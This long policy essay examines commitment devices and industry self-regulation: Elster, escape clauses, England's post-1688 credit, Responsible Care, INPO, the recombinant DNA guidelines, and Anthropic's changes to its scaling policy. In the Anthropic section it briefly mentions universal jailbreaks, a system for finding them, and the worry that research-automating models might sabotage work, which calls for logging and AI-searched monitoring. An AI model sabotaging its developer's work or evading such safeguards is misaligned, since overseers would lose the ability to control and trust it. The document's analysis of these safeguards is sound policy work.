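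A developer could make its limits harder to drop by giving an outside body sole power to approve a release, or by depositing money that it would forfeit if it broke its promise. It could delay any amendment to its rules by six months. Its leaders could also refuse to hear customers' offers for a model that hadn't yet passed its tests.

In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) changed his mind about how far the image of Ulysses tied to the mast fits politics. He credits a comment by Jens Arup Seip, a Norwegian historian, who told him that nobody in politics tries to tie his own hands and that people try "only to bind others". Elster thinks this goes too far, but finds it more accurate than the idea that constitutions are mainly a way for their makers to restrain themselves. He notes that Ulysses also constrained others, by putting wax in the rowers' ears.

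A safety framework may bind people other than those who wrote it. A chief executive who writes a limit and can later have it rewritten has restrained his product managers much more than himself. The limit may also restrain his successor, or his rivals if lawmakers copy it. It can still be a good limit, but to judge whether a company has bound itself, a reader needs to know who must obey the rule and who can change it.

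Ulysses' crew also had to work out which Ulysses to trust, the one who gave the order or the one tied to the mast. Pelc (2026) puts this problem to his students in *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book. In the story, the crew should trust the earlier order. But a captain tied to the mast might also be shouting about a rock that nobody had foreseen.

### When keeping the rule does harm

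In the title chapter of *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster quotes Spinoza's remark that even the kings of Persia, whom their subjects worshipped as gods, couldn't repeal an established law. Spinoza cites Daniel 6, in which officials who want to destroy Daniel persuade King Darius to forbid prayer to anyone but the king for thirty days. Daniel prays to his God anyway. Darius spends the day trying to save him but can't change the law, so he has Daniel thrown to the lions. The law was credible, and it forced the king to do something he thought was wrong. The story also supports Seip, since the officials designed the law to bind somebody else.

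Most bad rules come from ignorance rather than deliberate design. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, writes about central banks, whose designers don't know what shocks will come and can't be sure their model of the economy is right. A 2 per cent inflation target may suit most years but be badly wrong during a war or a bank run. People who write rules for AI probably know even less, because they have to set limits for models that don't exist yet.

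Suppose hospitals are using Heron to find and repair weaknesses in their computers when criminals get hold of a similar model. The developer's safeguards are late, and it has promised to withdraw Heron until they are finished. The promise was meant to prevent attacks, but withdrawing Heron now would leave the hospitals more exposed to them. If the penalty for breaking the promise is large enough, the developer will withdraw Heron anyway.

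Even an ordinary mistake in a test can cause a large loss. Suppose that in a third of the cases where the developer would have to pause, the test is wrong and the model is safe. These cases have a 10 per cent chance of occurring, and the developer would lose 15 in each, so its expected loss from pauses that protect nobody is 1.5. An exception for faulty tests would avoid that loss, but it would be worthwhile only if the resulting drop in outsiders' trust was worth less than 1.5 to the developer. The drop might be much larger if outsiders expected the developer to call every inconvenient test faulty.

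Refusing to accept a heavy penalty for breaking a promise is weak evidence of bad faith. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992) argue in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* that governments hold back from strong promises about their currencies largely because these carry heavier penalties if broken. Both a cautious government that expects surprises and a dishonest one may choose a weak promise for that reason.

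### Escape clauses

One partial remedy economists had for the inflation problem was to appoint a central banker who disliked inflation more than the public did. This banker keeps prices steadier but does too little for jobs when a shock hits the economy. In 1992 Lohmann proposed letting the government overrule the banker if it accepted a penalty for doing so.

Suppose the government would lose 4 by overruling the banker, perhaps in votes and investor confidence. After a moderate shock, it would lose 3 if she refused to help, so it leaves her alone. After a severe shock, it would lose 10 if she refused, so it would overrule her. She expects this and eases her policy until the government's loss falls to 4, when it no longer gains by overruling her. The country therefore has a strict rule in normal times and a flexible one in a crisis, and in the model the government never has to overrule the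 banker.

The result depends on how hard it is for the government to overrule the banker. If it were effortless, she would have to do whatever the government wanted, and people would expect inflation again. If it were impossible, she could ignore any crisis. Lohmann showed that, with the right level of difficulty, this arrangement works better than a fully independent banker, whether that banker shares the public's views or is stricter. Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, object that this result assumes a government can precisely choose both the banker's preferences and how hard she is to overrule, which they consider implausible.

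Lohmann's result also makes company records harder to interpret. If a developer's leaders have never overruled their safety staff, the staff may be powerful, or they may have learned which recommendations the leaders would reject and stopped making them.

Some countries have clauses of this sort. The British Treasury can instruct the Bank of England for a limited time in "extreme economic circumstances", and New Zealand's government can overrule its central bank in a crisis. Mihov and Sibert doubt that anyone can define such circumstances precisely, so an opportunistic government may claim an emergency too soon. A good clause therefore needs a stated trigger that other people can check. For Heron's developer, "if the national cybersecurity agency asks in writing for continued access" is a much better trigger than "if a pause would do harm", though it won't cover every surprise.

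Using the clause must also carry a penalty. In the pause example, the developer loses 15 from an ordinary pause. Suppose it would lose 40 from a pause during the attack on the hospitals, counting the damage to its customers and the blame it would face. If the penalty for using the clause is 20, the developer will pause in the ordinary case and override the rule in the emergency. With a penalty of 10 it would use the clause every time, and with a penalty of 50 it never would.

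Dropping its own limit can hurt a company's reputation, but only if somebody is watching. Lohmann compares a man who asks a woman over dinner how she would feel about marrying him with a couple who exchange vows in church before their relatives. The man can later claim that he was misunderstood, which would be harder for the couple. She adds that audiences differ in what they can punish and forgive. Voters can remove a government, but few of them follow monetary policy closely enough to recognise a good excuse, and the specialists who do have little power at an election. Germany's central bank regularly missed its money supply targets and explained why to a small expert audience, and its reputation didn't suffer.

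AI developers also have expert audiences, including researchers they want to hire. This could give these experts more power over a developer than Lohmann's specialists have over a government. They can excuse a developer's sensible exception to its own rules, but only if it publishes enough for them to judge the exception.

Finally, someone other than the developer should decide whether a clause's trigger has occurred. A developer can avoid a pause by declaring an emergency, so its declaration is weak evidence that there is one. A clause with a vague trigger needs an especially independent judge, because the judge has more to decide. But Mihov and Sibert report the well-known objection that asking a government to police its central bank merely moves the commitment problem to the government. The same objection applies to a judge whom the developer appoints and can dismiss.

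Mihov and Sibert prefer a committee whose members serve overlapping terms to a system of overrides. Some members always vote for stable prices, while others privately want more inflation, and the public can't tell them apart. A new member who wants more inflation has a reason to vote for stable prices at first, because a reputation for strictness will be useful later. If a shock is large enough, he values helping the economy more than his reputation, so he votes for inflation.

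### How England's kings became better borrowers

Early Stuart kings were unreliable borrowers. In 1617 James I raised about £100,000 in London at 10 per cent for one year. After a year he paid the interest but refused to repay the loan, and demanded that the lenders renew it. He then paid no interest for several years. The Crown cut the rate to 8 per cent in 1624 and repaid the money only in 1628. Historians speak of "forced loans" because the Crown had threatened the lenders to get the money.

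North and Weingast argue that the Glorious Revolution of 1688, in which Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary, made royal promises believable. The Crown now needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its loans, and it could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on new long-term loans. From 1694 the Bank of England handled the government's loans, and it couldn't lend to the Crown without Parliament's agreement. Parliament's side had by then removed two monarchs, so a king who ignored these limits had reason to fear being removed too.

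Parliament could have cheated lenders too. North and Weingast think it didn't because it represented wealthy people, including the state's lenders, and because the Crown and the courts restrained it. Parliament's consent mattered because its interests differed from the king's, as Tsebelis's account of veto players would suggest. The arrangement also helped the Crown by giving William enough money to fight France.

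Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to between 6 and 8 per cent by the end of the decade, and to 3 per cent in the 1730s. A government that suddenly borrows far more would normally pay higher interest, so North and Weingast take the falling rates as a sign that lenders saw less risk.

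Critics doubt that the Crown's credit improved as soon after the 1688 Revolution as North and Weingast suggest. Sussman and Yafeh's reply, *Constitutions and Commitment*, finds that the risk premium on British debt stayed high and even rose in the following decades, and that rates also moved a good deal with wars and political instability. North and Weingast's own figures are consistent with this doubt. The Crown paid between 6 and 30 per cent on small, short-term loans before the Revolution, so the 14 per cent rate of 1693 is weak evidence that lenders had become more confident. Other historians argue that the important improvements in taxation built up slowly from the Civil War onwards.

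Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, argues that 1688 was important but changes the explanation. He thinks lenders' property mattered less than whether the king would respect Parliament. Parliament dealt with this by granting taxes for short periods, so the king had to keep asking for them. Cox estimates how much of each monarch's income Parliament could cut off, discounted by 10 per cent for each year Parliament would have to wait. William and Mary had about £2.9 million a year, of which Parliament could end about £2.2 million within a year. After discounting, that was 69 per cent of their income, compared with 7 per cent for James II. Tax receipts averaged £1.53 million between 1665 and 1685 and had tripled by 1700.

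The evidence is therefore better on how much the Crown could raise than on how cheaply it could borrow. Even the larger sums may be partly due to Parliament's wish to win a war. The settlement is also a poor example of self-binding. As North and Weingast stress, its makers forced it on the Crown, often violently, which fits Seip's remark better than the story of Ulysses.

Investors probably come closest to Parliament's position at an AI company, because a developer that spends more than it earns has to keep asking them for money. But the Crown's lenders gained when it kept its word, whereas investors would bear much of the cost of a pause.

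## What happened when other industries wrote their own safety rules?

Chemical companies, nuclear operators and geneticists each wrote their own safety rules after a scare. Each group had a commitment problem, because a member that cut corners would save money or time while everyone shared the blame for an accident. Researchers have had decades to study the results, and in the chemical industry they could compare companies that adopted the rules with those that didn't.

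### Chemical companies

In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The American public blamed the whole industry. Favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In 1989 their trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

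Executives of chemical companies sat on the association's board, so the industry wrote these rules and could change them. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no pollution level that a company had to meet. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company might have met by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress every year. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

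King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members of Responsible Care cut their pollution faster than other companies. They used the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), covering 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of the most dangerous ones counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol.

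Large plants emit more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others, so King and Lenox estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit in each year and each branch of the industry. They scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that amount. A paint factory whose score falls from 0.5 to 0.3 has improved by 0.2 compared with other paint factories, even if all of them are getting cleaner.

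Members improved by 0.045 a year less than comparable non-members, a small gap equal to about a ninth of the standard deviation in companies' yearly improvement. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, although this second test relied only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. It is safer to conclude that membership didn't help than that it did harm.

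They also compared the years before and after Responsible Care began. The yearly rate of emissions reduction increased by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 among members, possibly because activists and regulators turned their attention to the companies outside the programme. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a company could truthfully point to great progress since 1989 without any evidence that the programme had caused it.

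Part of the explanation may be who joined. Members tended to be large and well known, with a lot to lose from a bad reputation, but they also polluted more than other companies of their size and type. A heavy polluter could use membership to look as clean as everyone else. King and Lenox admit that members may have seemed to pollute more only because they reported their emissions more carefully.

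The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan had described a similar pattern in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations often adopt formal rules because others expect them to, then keep those rules separate from the daily work, which they called decoupling. This can happen without anyone lying. A company might sincerely adopt the codes, appoint a coordinator and hold the meetings while its engineers run the plant as before. Meyer and Rowan also expected such organisations to avoid close inspection, since it would expose the gap. Their article is theoretical. King and Lenox measured emissions, not what managers were thinking, so their results fit the argument but don't prove it.

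The industry responded to the criticism and seemed to be learning from the evidence. A spokesman said in The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the association had replaced its codes with a modernised management system and added a security programme that outsiders would verify. From 2005 members had to have an outside auditor certify them. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits his work with Lenox with helping to bring about the reform.

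The reform's effects were disappointing. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from member and non-member plants before and after certification became compulsory, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It found no statistically discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) made a similar comparison of accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect, though it could have missed a modest benefit because accidents are rare.

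One likely reason is that the auditors certified management systems, so they could confirm that a company had a procedure for reducing waste and followed it even if the company emitted as much as before. The association also kept control of who oversaw it. According to Gadfly's *Environmental Ethics*, a hostile account, the industry abolished the programme's public advisory panel in 2000 and its successor in 2006.

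### Nuclear operators

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect one another. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first in-depth account of INPO, Rees judged it a surprising success. As his title suggests, each company depended on the safety of even the worst-run plant in the country, because a second accident could have turned the public against all of them.

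About every two years, a team from INPO and other power companies examines each plant. The chief executive personally receives the team's findings, which stay private. The chief executives also meet privately at a yearly conference, where they see their plants ranked from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said in Claims Journal (2010) that he always knew what was happening at his company's two nuclear units but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units.

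Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024) reports that one mutual insurer covers essentially all the property of American nuclear utilities. The insurer considers a plant's INPO grade when it sets the premium, so a poor grade can cost the utility more. Because the members of a mutual insurer share its losses, each also has a financial reason to care how the others run their plants.

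Power company executives fill every seat on INPO's board, as World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports. So the industry had about as much formal control over INPO as chemical companies had over Responsible Care. If INPO worked better, the reason must be something other than who could change the rules.

King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, suggest three differences. The nuclear industry had fewer companies, regulation limited economic competition between them, and a government body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), could punish a company that ignored its peers. The NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", can close a plant. INPO twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, and in one case the NRC ordered the plant to shut.

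Claims Journal instead credits demanding private reviews and the involvement of chief executives, not federal authority or penalties. The history of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that this explanation is incomplete. INPO criticised the plant for years, but its owner didn't fix it. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then attacked the owner's recovery plan, and the company's chairman and president left in 1988. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better once the plant was losing money.

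American plants improved. In the 1980s a typical reactor produced about 63 per cent of its maximum annual output, and by 2010 it produced about 91 per cent. The average reactor went from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none, and workers' routine exposure to radiation fell by a factor of six. INPO's president, Jim Ellis, gave these figures to the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because every American operator belonged to it and there were no non-members for comparison. The NRC also tightened its requirements after Three Mile Island, and owners had a financial reason to improve because reliable plants earn more.

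But INPO's reviewers and the NRC's inspectors visited the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for years without noticing that acid was eating through the thick steel of the reactor's lid. When workers found the damage in 2002, only a thin lining was left there to hold in the pressure. Some critics thought the NRC had left too much to the industry. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) takes its title from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that his agency had given in to pressure and essentially left the industry to regulate itself.

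The oil industry tried to copy INPO after the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010. The spill commission wanted self-policing to supplement government oversight, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. The commission also warned against putting the new body inside the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby. The industry did so anyway in 2011, when the institute created the Center for Offshore Safety, whereas INPO is not allowed to lobby for nuclear power.

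*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010), examines the conditions under which companies keep their promises to regulate themselves. Short and Toffel studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Under an EPA policy, companies could get lower penalties if they found their own violations, reported them and promised to keep policing themselves.

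Plants were more likely to keep their promise to police themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law. Frequent inspection therefore seems to support self-policing, although plants chose whether to make the promise, so unmeasured differences between them may explain some of the pattern. These findings help explain why Responsible Care struggled, since no one inspected members for compliance with its codes in the early years and the programme attracted companies with worse records.

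### Geneticists

Chemical companies and nuclear operators mostly added rules, while geneticists later removed many of theirs. The geneticists' experience is the best case that learning more can justify loosening a safety rule.

In the early 1970s scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. Some feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer or untreatable infections. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments. These included giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and inserting DNA from viruses that cause tumours. In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched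 to its estimated danger.

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory with standard safety practices, to P4, a sealed laboratory with airlocks. Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines banned some experiments, such as cloning the genes for botulinum toxin. Scientists who broke the guidelines could lose their NIH grants, while private companies followed them voluntarily. The NIH's director could change the guidelines with advice from a committee, after publishing a proposal and inviting comments.

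Many scientists found the rules slow and excessive, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter and soon regretted it. Others thought the rules were too weak. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied them. Members of Congress proposed laws that would also have covered private companies, but none passed.

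The NIH began to relax the guidelines at the end of 1978. In January 1980 it allowed most experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the standard laboratory bacterium, at the lowest containment level, P1, and it soon exempted most of them from the guidelines. In 1976, putting random pieces of monkey DNA into K-12 had required either a P4 laboratory or a P3 laboratory with the most thoroughly tested strain of weakened bacteria.

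Several kinds of evidence supported the change. K-12 had lived in laboratories since the 1920s, and when volunteers swallowed large doses, it soon disappeared from their intestines. In June 1977, infectious disease specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that inserting foreign DNA was very unlikely to make K-12 cause an epidemic. Scientists also discovered that animal genes contain long interruptions that bacteria can't remove, so many of them would not work in bacteria.

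Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at the NIH ran the most direct test by trying to make a feared accident happen. In a P4 laboratory, they put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into K-12. Mice fed or injected with bacteria carrying the viral DNA on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, did not catch the virus. Some other preparations infected mice after injection, but much less readily than the virus itself.

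Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon objected in 1979 that people found these results too reassuring, since some of the mice had become infected. The historian Susan Wright argued more broadly in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the Falmouth meeting had concentrated on whether K-12 could cause an epidemic and given too little attention to other dangers, including those to laboratory workers. She also thought the scientists had agreed partly because they wanted to avoid legislation. The timing gives her some support, because Rowe and Martin published their results in March 1979, after the NIH had started to relax the guidelines.

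Even so, on most of the tests for learning, this case does better than any other in this section. The NIH relaxed the rules most for K-12, the organism that scientists had studied most, and kept strict ones for dangerous pathogens. It published its proposals so critics could object before they took effect. When it loosened the limits in 1978, it also added more people from outside science to the committee that advised on them. People protecting their own authority would be more likely to loosen the limits and keep the decisions to themselves. In 1982 the committee rejected a proposal from two prominent biologists, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, to make the guidelines voluntary.

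Decades of work with the bacterium E. coli K-12 have produced no epidemic of the kind people feared in 1974. This is good evidence that the original rules were stricter than they needed to be for this bacterium. It doesn't show that the rules were a mistake in 1976, because nobody had the test results then.

Organisations routinely revise their rules even where no one is arguing about danger. In *The Dynamics of Rules* (2000), James March, Martin Schulz and Xueguang Zhou traced the written rules of Stanford University over nearly a century. They found that outside events, such as new government requirements, and internal reorganisations both prompted changes. A change to one rule could affect the chance of a change to another, and a rule's past revisions affected what happened to it later. The university also created new rules more slowly as existing ones accumulated, perhaps because it had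 already dealt with many of the problems that called for them.

The study covers only Stanford, and most of the rules had nothing to do with catastrophe, but it does provide a baseline. An AI developer that revises its framework several times a year may be responding to pressure from rivals, or it may be adapting to unusually fast change as a university would. The number of revisions alone can't show which, so this report later examines whether the revisions made the rules stricter or looser and what prompted them.

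### How closely AI resembles these cases

Frontier AI developers have something in common with each of these groups:

| | Chemical companies | Nuclear operators | Geneticists | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many follow the rules | About 180 companies around 2000 | 26 utilities in 2010 | Every laboratory with relevant NIH funding | A handful at the frontier |
| What they compete for | Customers | Little, under regulated prices | Discoveries and grants | Customers, staff and investors |
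| What outsiders can measure | Toxic emissions | Shutdowns and radiation doses | Infections among laboratory workers | Incidents and test results |
| Who could punish a breach | In practice, nobody | The NRC | The NIH, by withdrawing grants | Depends on new and mostly untested laws |

The small number of AI developers should make self-regulation easier. In the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), David Victor, a policy scholar on INPO's advisory board, argues that a few companies could control most of the frontier market through a shared body. But small groups can also shut others out. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Competition law can also weaken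 an industry's rules. King and Lenox mention it as one reason the chemical association could do little to punish its members.

AI developers compete far more than nuclear utilities did. INPO's reviews depended on inspectors who knew how to run a reactor, and a utility could lend its best engineers to inspect a plant in another state because the two companies seldom competed for customers. Victor expects AI companies to be much less willing to lend important employees, because they fear losing them or giving away secrets. He thinks well-paid independent engineers could inspect AI companies instead, but no one has tried it on that scale.

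It is also unclear how much AI developers share a reputation. People who lived more than a few miles from a chemical plant didn't distinguish between companies, so a careless company's accident hurt careful companies too. A bad enough AI accident might have the same effect, but after a smaller one, customers might switch to a rival they consider safer. The prospect of losing customers this way gives each developer a reason to be careful, but less reason to help the others improve.

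Measurement is probably the biggest difficulty. Factories had to report their emissions to the government every year, whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care, so King and Lenox could show that the programme was failing. They thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. There is no equivalent yearly figure for the risk that an AI model will help someone build a weapon. Developers run most of the tests, and Anthropic's early evaluations showed that a weak test can make a capable model look harmless. If members of an AI safety programme did no better than non-members, outsiders might not find out for years.

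The geneticists' experience is also hard to apply to AI, because K-12 stayed much the same while they studied it, so results from 1977 were still valid in 1980. An AI developer may release a more capable model before finishing a careful study of the current one. The developer could still learn something lasting, such as that a certain kind of test is unreliable. But evidence that one model was safe with weak safeguards is a poor reason to loosen them for its successor, just as the NIH's decision to relax its rules for K-12 would not have justified relaxing them for a new and more dangerous bacterium.

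AI companies have started to plan their own shared safety body. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a body that would test the most powerful systems before release, with the industry probably paying for most of it. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers. OpenAI said in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that by then the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. They had originally wanted the federal government to supervise the body, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

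This removes much of what makes FINRA effective. The law requires most American firms that sell securities to the public to belong to FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees FINRA and must approve most changes to its rules. Without mandatory membership, penalties and federal oversight, an AI version would look more like Responsible Care, in which members could ignore the codes without penalty and the industry could rewrite them.

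The voluntary accord that six American technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 goes somewhat further. In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Chemical companies also hired auditors, but researchers found no effect on their emissions or accidents. An AI auditor would have a better chance of improving safety if it tested the models and safeguards directly and could report a failure to someone with the power to stop a release.

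## Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause?

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of new models, or hold back their release, whenever its safeguards fell behind what the models could do. In February 2026 it withdrew that promise, mainly because it thought the world might be no safer if one careful company stopped alone. That November it announced that it was delaying a training run, although none of its rules required it to.

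### The policy before 2026

The first policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models Anthropic had in 2023. ASL-3 was a stricter set for models that could, for instance, help people make biological weapons. Anthropic described these two levels in detail, and it could soon build the safeguards they required. It left ASL-4 and above mostly blank, later explaining that it couldn't yet tell what safeguards would suit models several generations away. The safeguards at those higher levels were the most likely to force a long pause.

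The nine editions up to July 2026 were:

| Version | Date | Notable contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promise to pause; full tests every three months |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Full tests every six months; new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; no more promise to define tests a level ahead |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Skilled insiders outside the ASL-3 security standard |
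| 3.0 | February 2026 | No promise to pause; Risk Reports and a Roadmap |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer research threshold; statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | More say for the Long-Term Benefit Trust over outside review |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| Ninth edition | July 2026 | Unredacted Risk Reports for at least 200 employees rather than all with regular clearance |

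Anthropic published version 2.0 together with a list of places where it had fallen short of version 1.0. Besides the late tests and the substituted tasks, it had missed a required safety margin in one area. Version 1.0 called for tests sensitive enough to catch a model that would need six times as much computing effort to become dangerous. Anthropic found that its methods couldn't measure such a margin, so it relied on rough predictions and then removed the figure from the policy.

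The new edition also doubled the maximum time between full rounds of tests, though a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) would still trigger a round sooner. The change had a sensible aim, to avoid rushed tests, but a model could now improve for twice as long before anybody checked it thoroughly. Anthropic concluded from its first year that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed to track its own compliance better. The new edition repeated its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

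The timing of the spring 2025 changes makes them look worse. In version 2.1, on 31 March, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. Anthropic argued that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. But it began using ASL-3 that May, so the old promise would have required tests for ASL-4 within about two months of the change.

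Anthropic added the footnote excluding skilled insiders in version 2.2, on 14 May. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under the ASL-3 security standard. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, than through theft. It also reasoned that few employees could steal the model. With models that do AI research, it worried mainly about sabotage by the model itself.

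This may well be right, although a thief could also pass a stolen model on to many people. But the same reasoning would have held in October 2024, when Anthropic set out which attackers the standard covered. Anthropic most likely made the change that week because the standard was about to apply.

### What version 3.0 put in its place

The difference between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations to the industry matters most at the higher thresholds. If a model could help people with an ordinary science degree make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic expected to meet its recommended standard on its own. If a model could help an expert team cause something far worse than Covid-19, it recommended that developers be able to resist even well-funded attackers. That would probably require the fourth of five security levels described by RAND, a research organisation. On its own,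 Anthropic promised only to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of request and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats.

For AI that automates research, the recommendations include internal controls that even a company's chief executive couldn't bypass. At that threshold, Anthropic itself planned to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for problems, pursue ambitious security research, and check more systematically that its models behave as intended.

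In an appendix, Anthropic set out when it would take its competitors into account. The first two of its three scenarios concern "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as ones that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one:

- Anthropic has built or is about to build a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It will then delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
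- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell.
- A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy with no more effort or expense. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

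These conditions don't cover the situation that worried Anthropic most, in which it is level with several developers and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic may delay in that case but hasn't promised to. One careless rival is therefore enough to release it from the second condition. Anthropic admitted that it would often lack the information to tell which situation it was in.

The old promise had given staff a reason to finish safeguards on time, because an unfinished safeguard could delay a launch. Anthropic wanted its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, to motivate them in the same way. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic grades its progress in public and has said it will try not to lower a goal merely because it can't reach it.

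There is some evidence that this works. One goal was to build an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders to whom Anthropic offers rewards for doing so. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company finished the system in October 2026, nearly three months early, after comparing it with rewards programmes run between April and September. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, and it had "moderate confidence" of success from the start. A harder goal that would delay a product would be a better test.

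Anthropic must acknowledge in its Risk Reports when a model poses significant risk, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If it cites rivals to justify going ahead, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to press for regulation. Anthropic could therefore disclose that it considers a model dangerous and is going ahead anyway, although the old policy was meant to rule out going ahead in such cases.

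### The reasons Anthropic gave

When it introduced version 3.0, Anthropic listed several successes of the old policy. Staff had built better screening of questions and answers to meet the ASL-3 standard, and had done so at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had begun to require developers to publish such frameworks.

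The thresholds had worked less well. Anthropic had expected a clear moment when a model became dangerous, which it could use to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick biology tests. Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to prove that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

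Anthropic was also disappointed with governments. It knew in 2023 that one developer might not be able to build the safeguards for the most capable models alone, and it hoped governments would be helping by the time it needed them. But governments moved slowly, and American policy shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described the highest security level, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

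Anthropic said it could have made ASL-4 and ASL-5 easy to meet by defining them loosely, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy. Instead, it changed the policy openly before its models reached those levels. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches.

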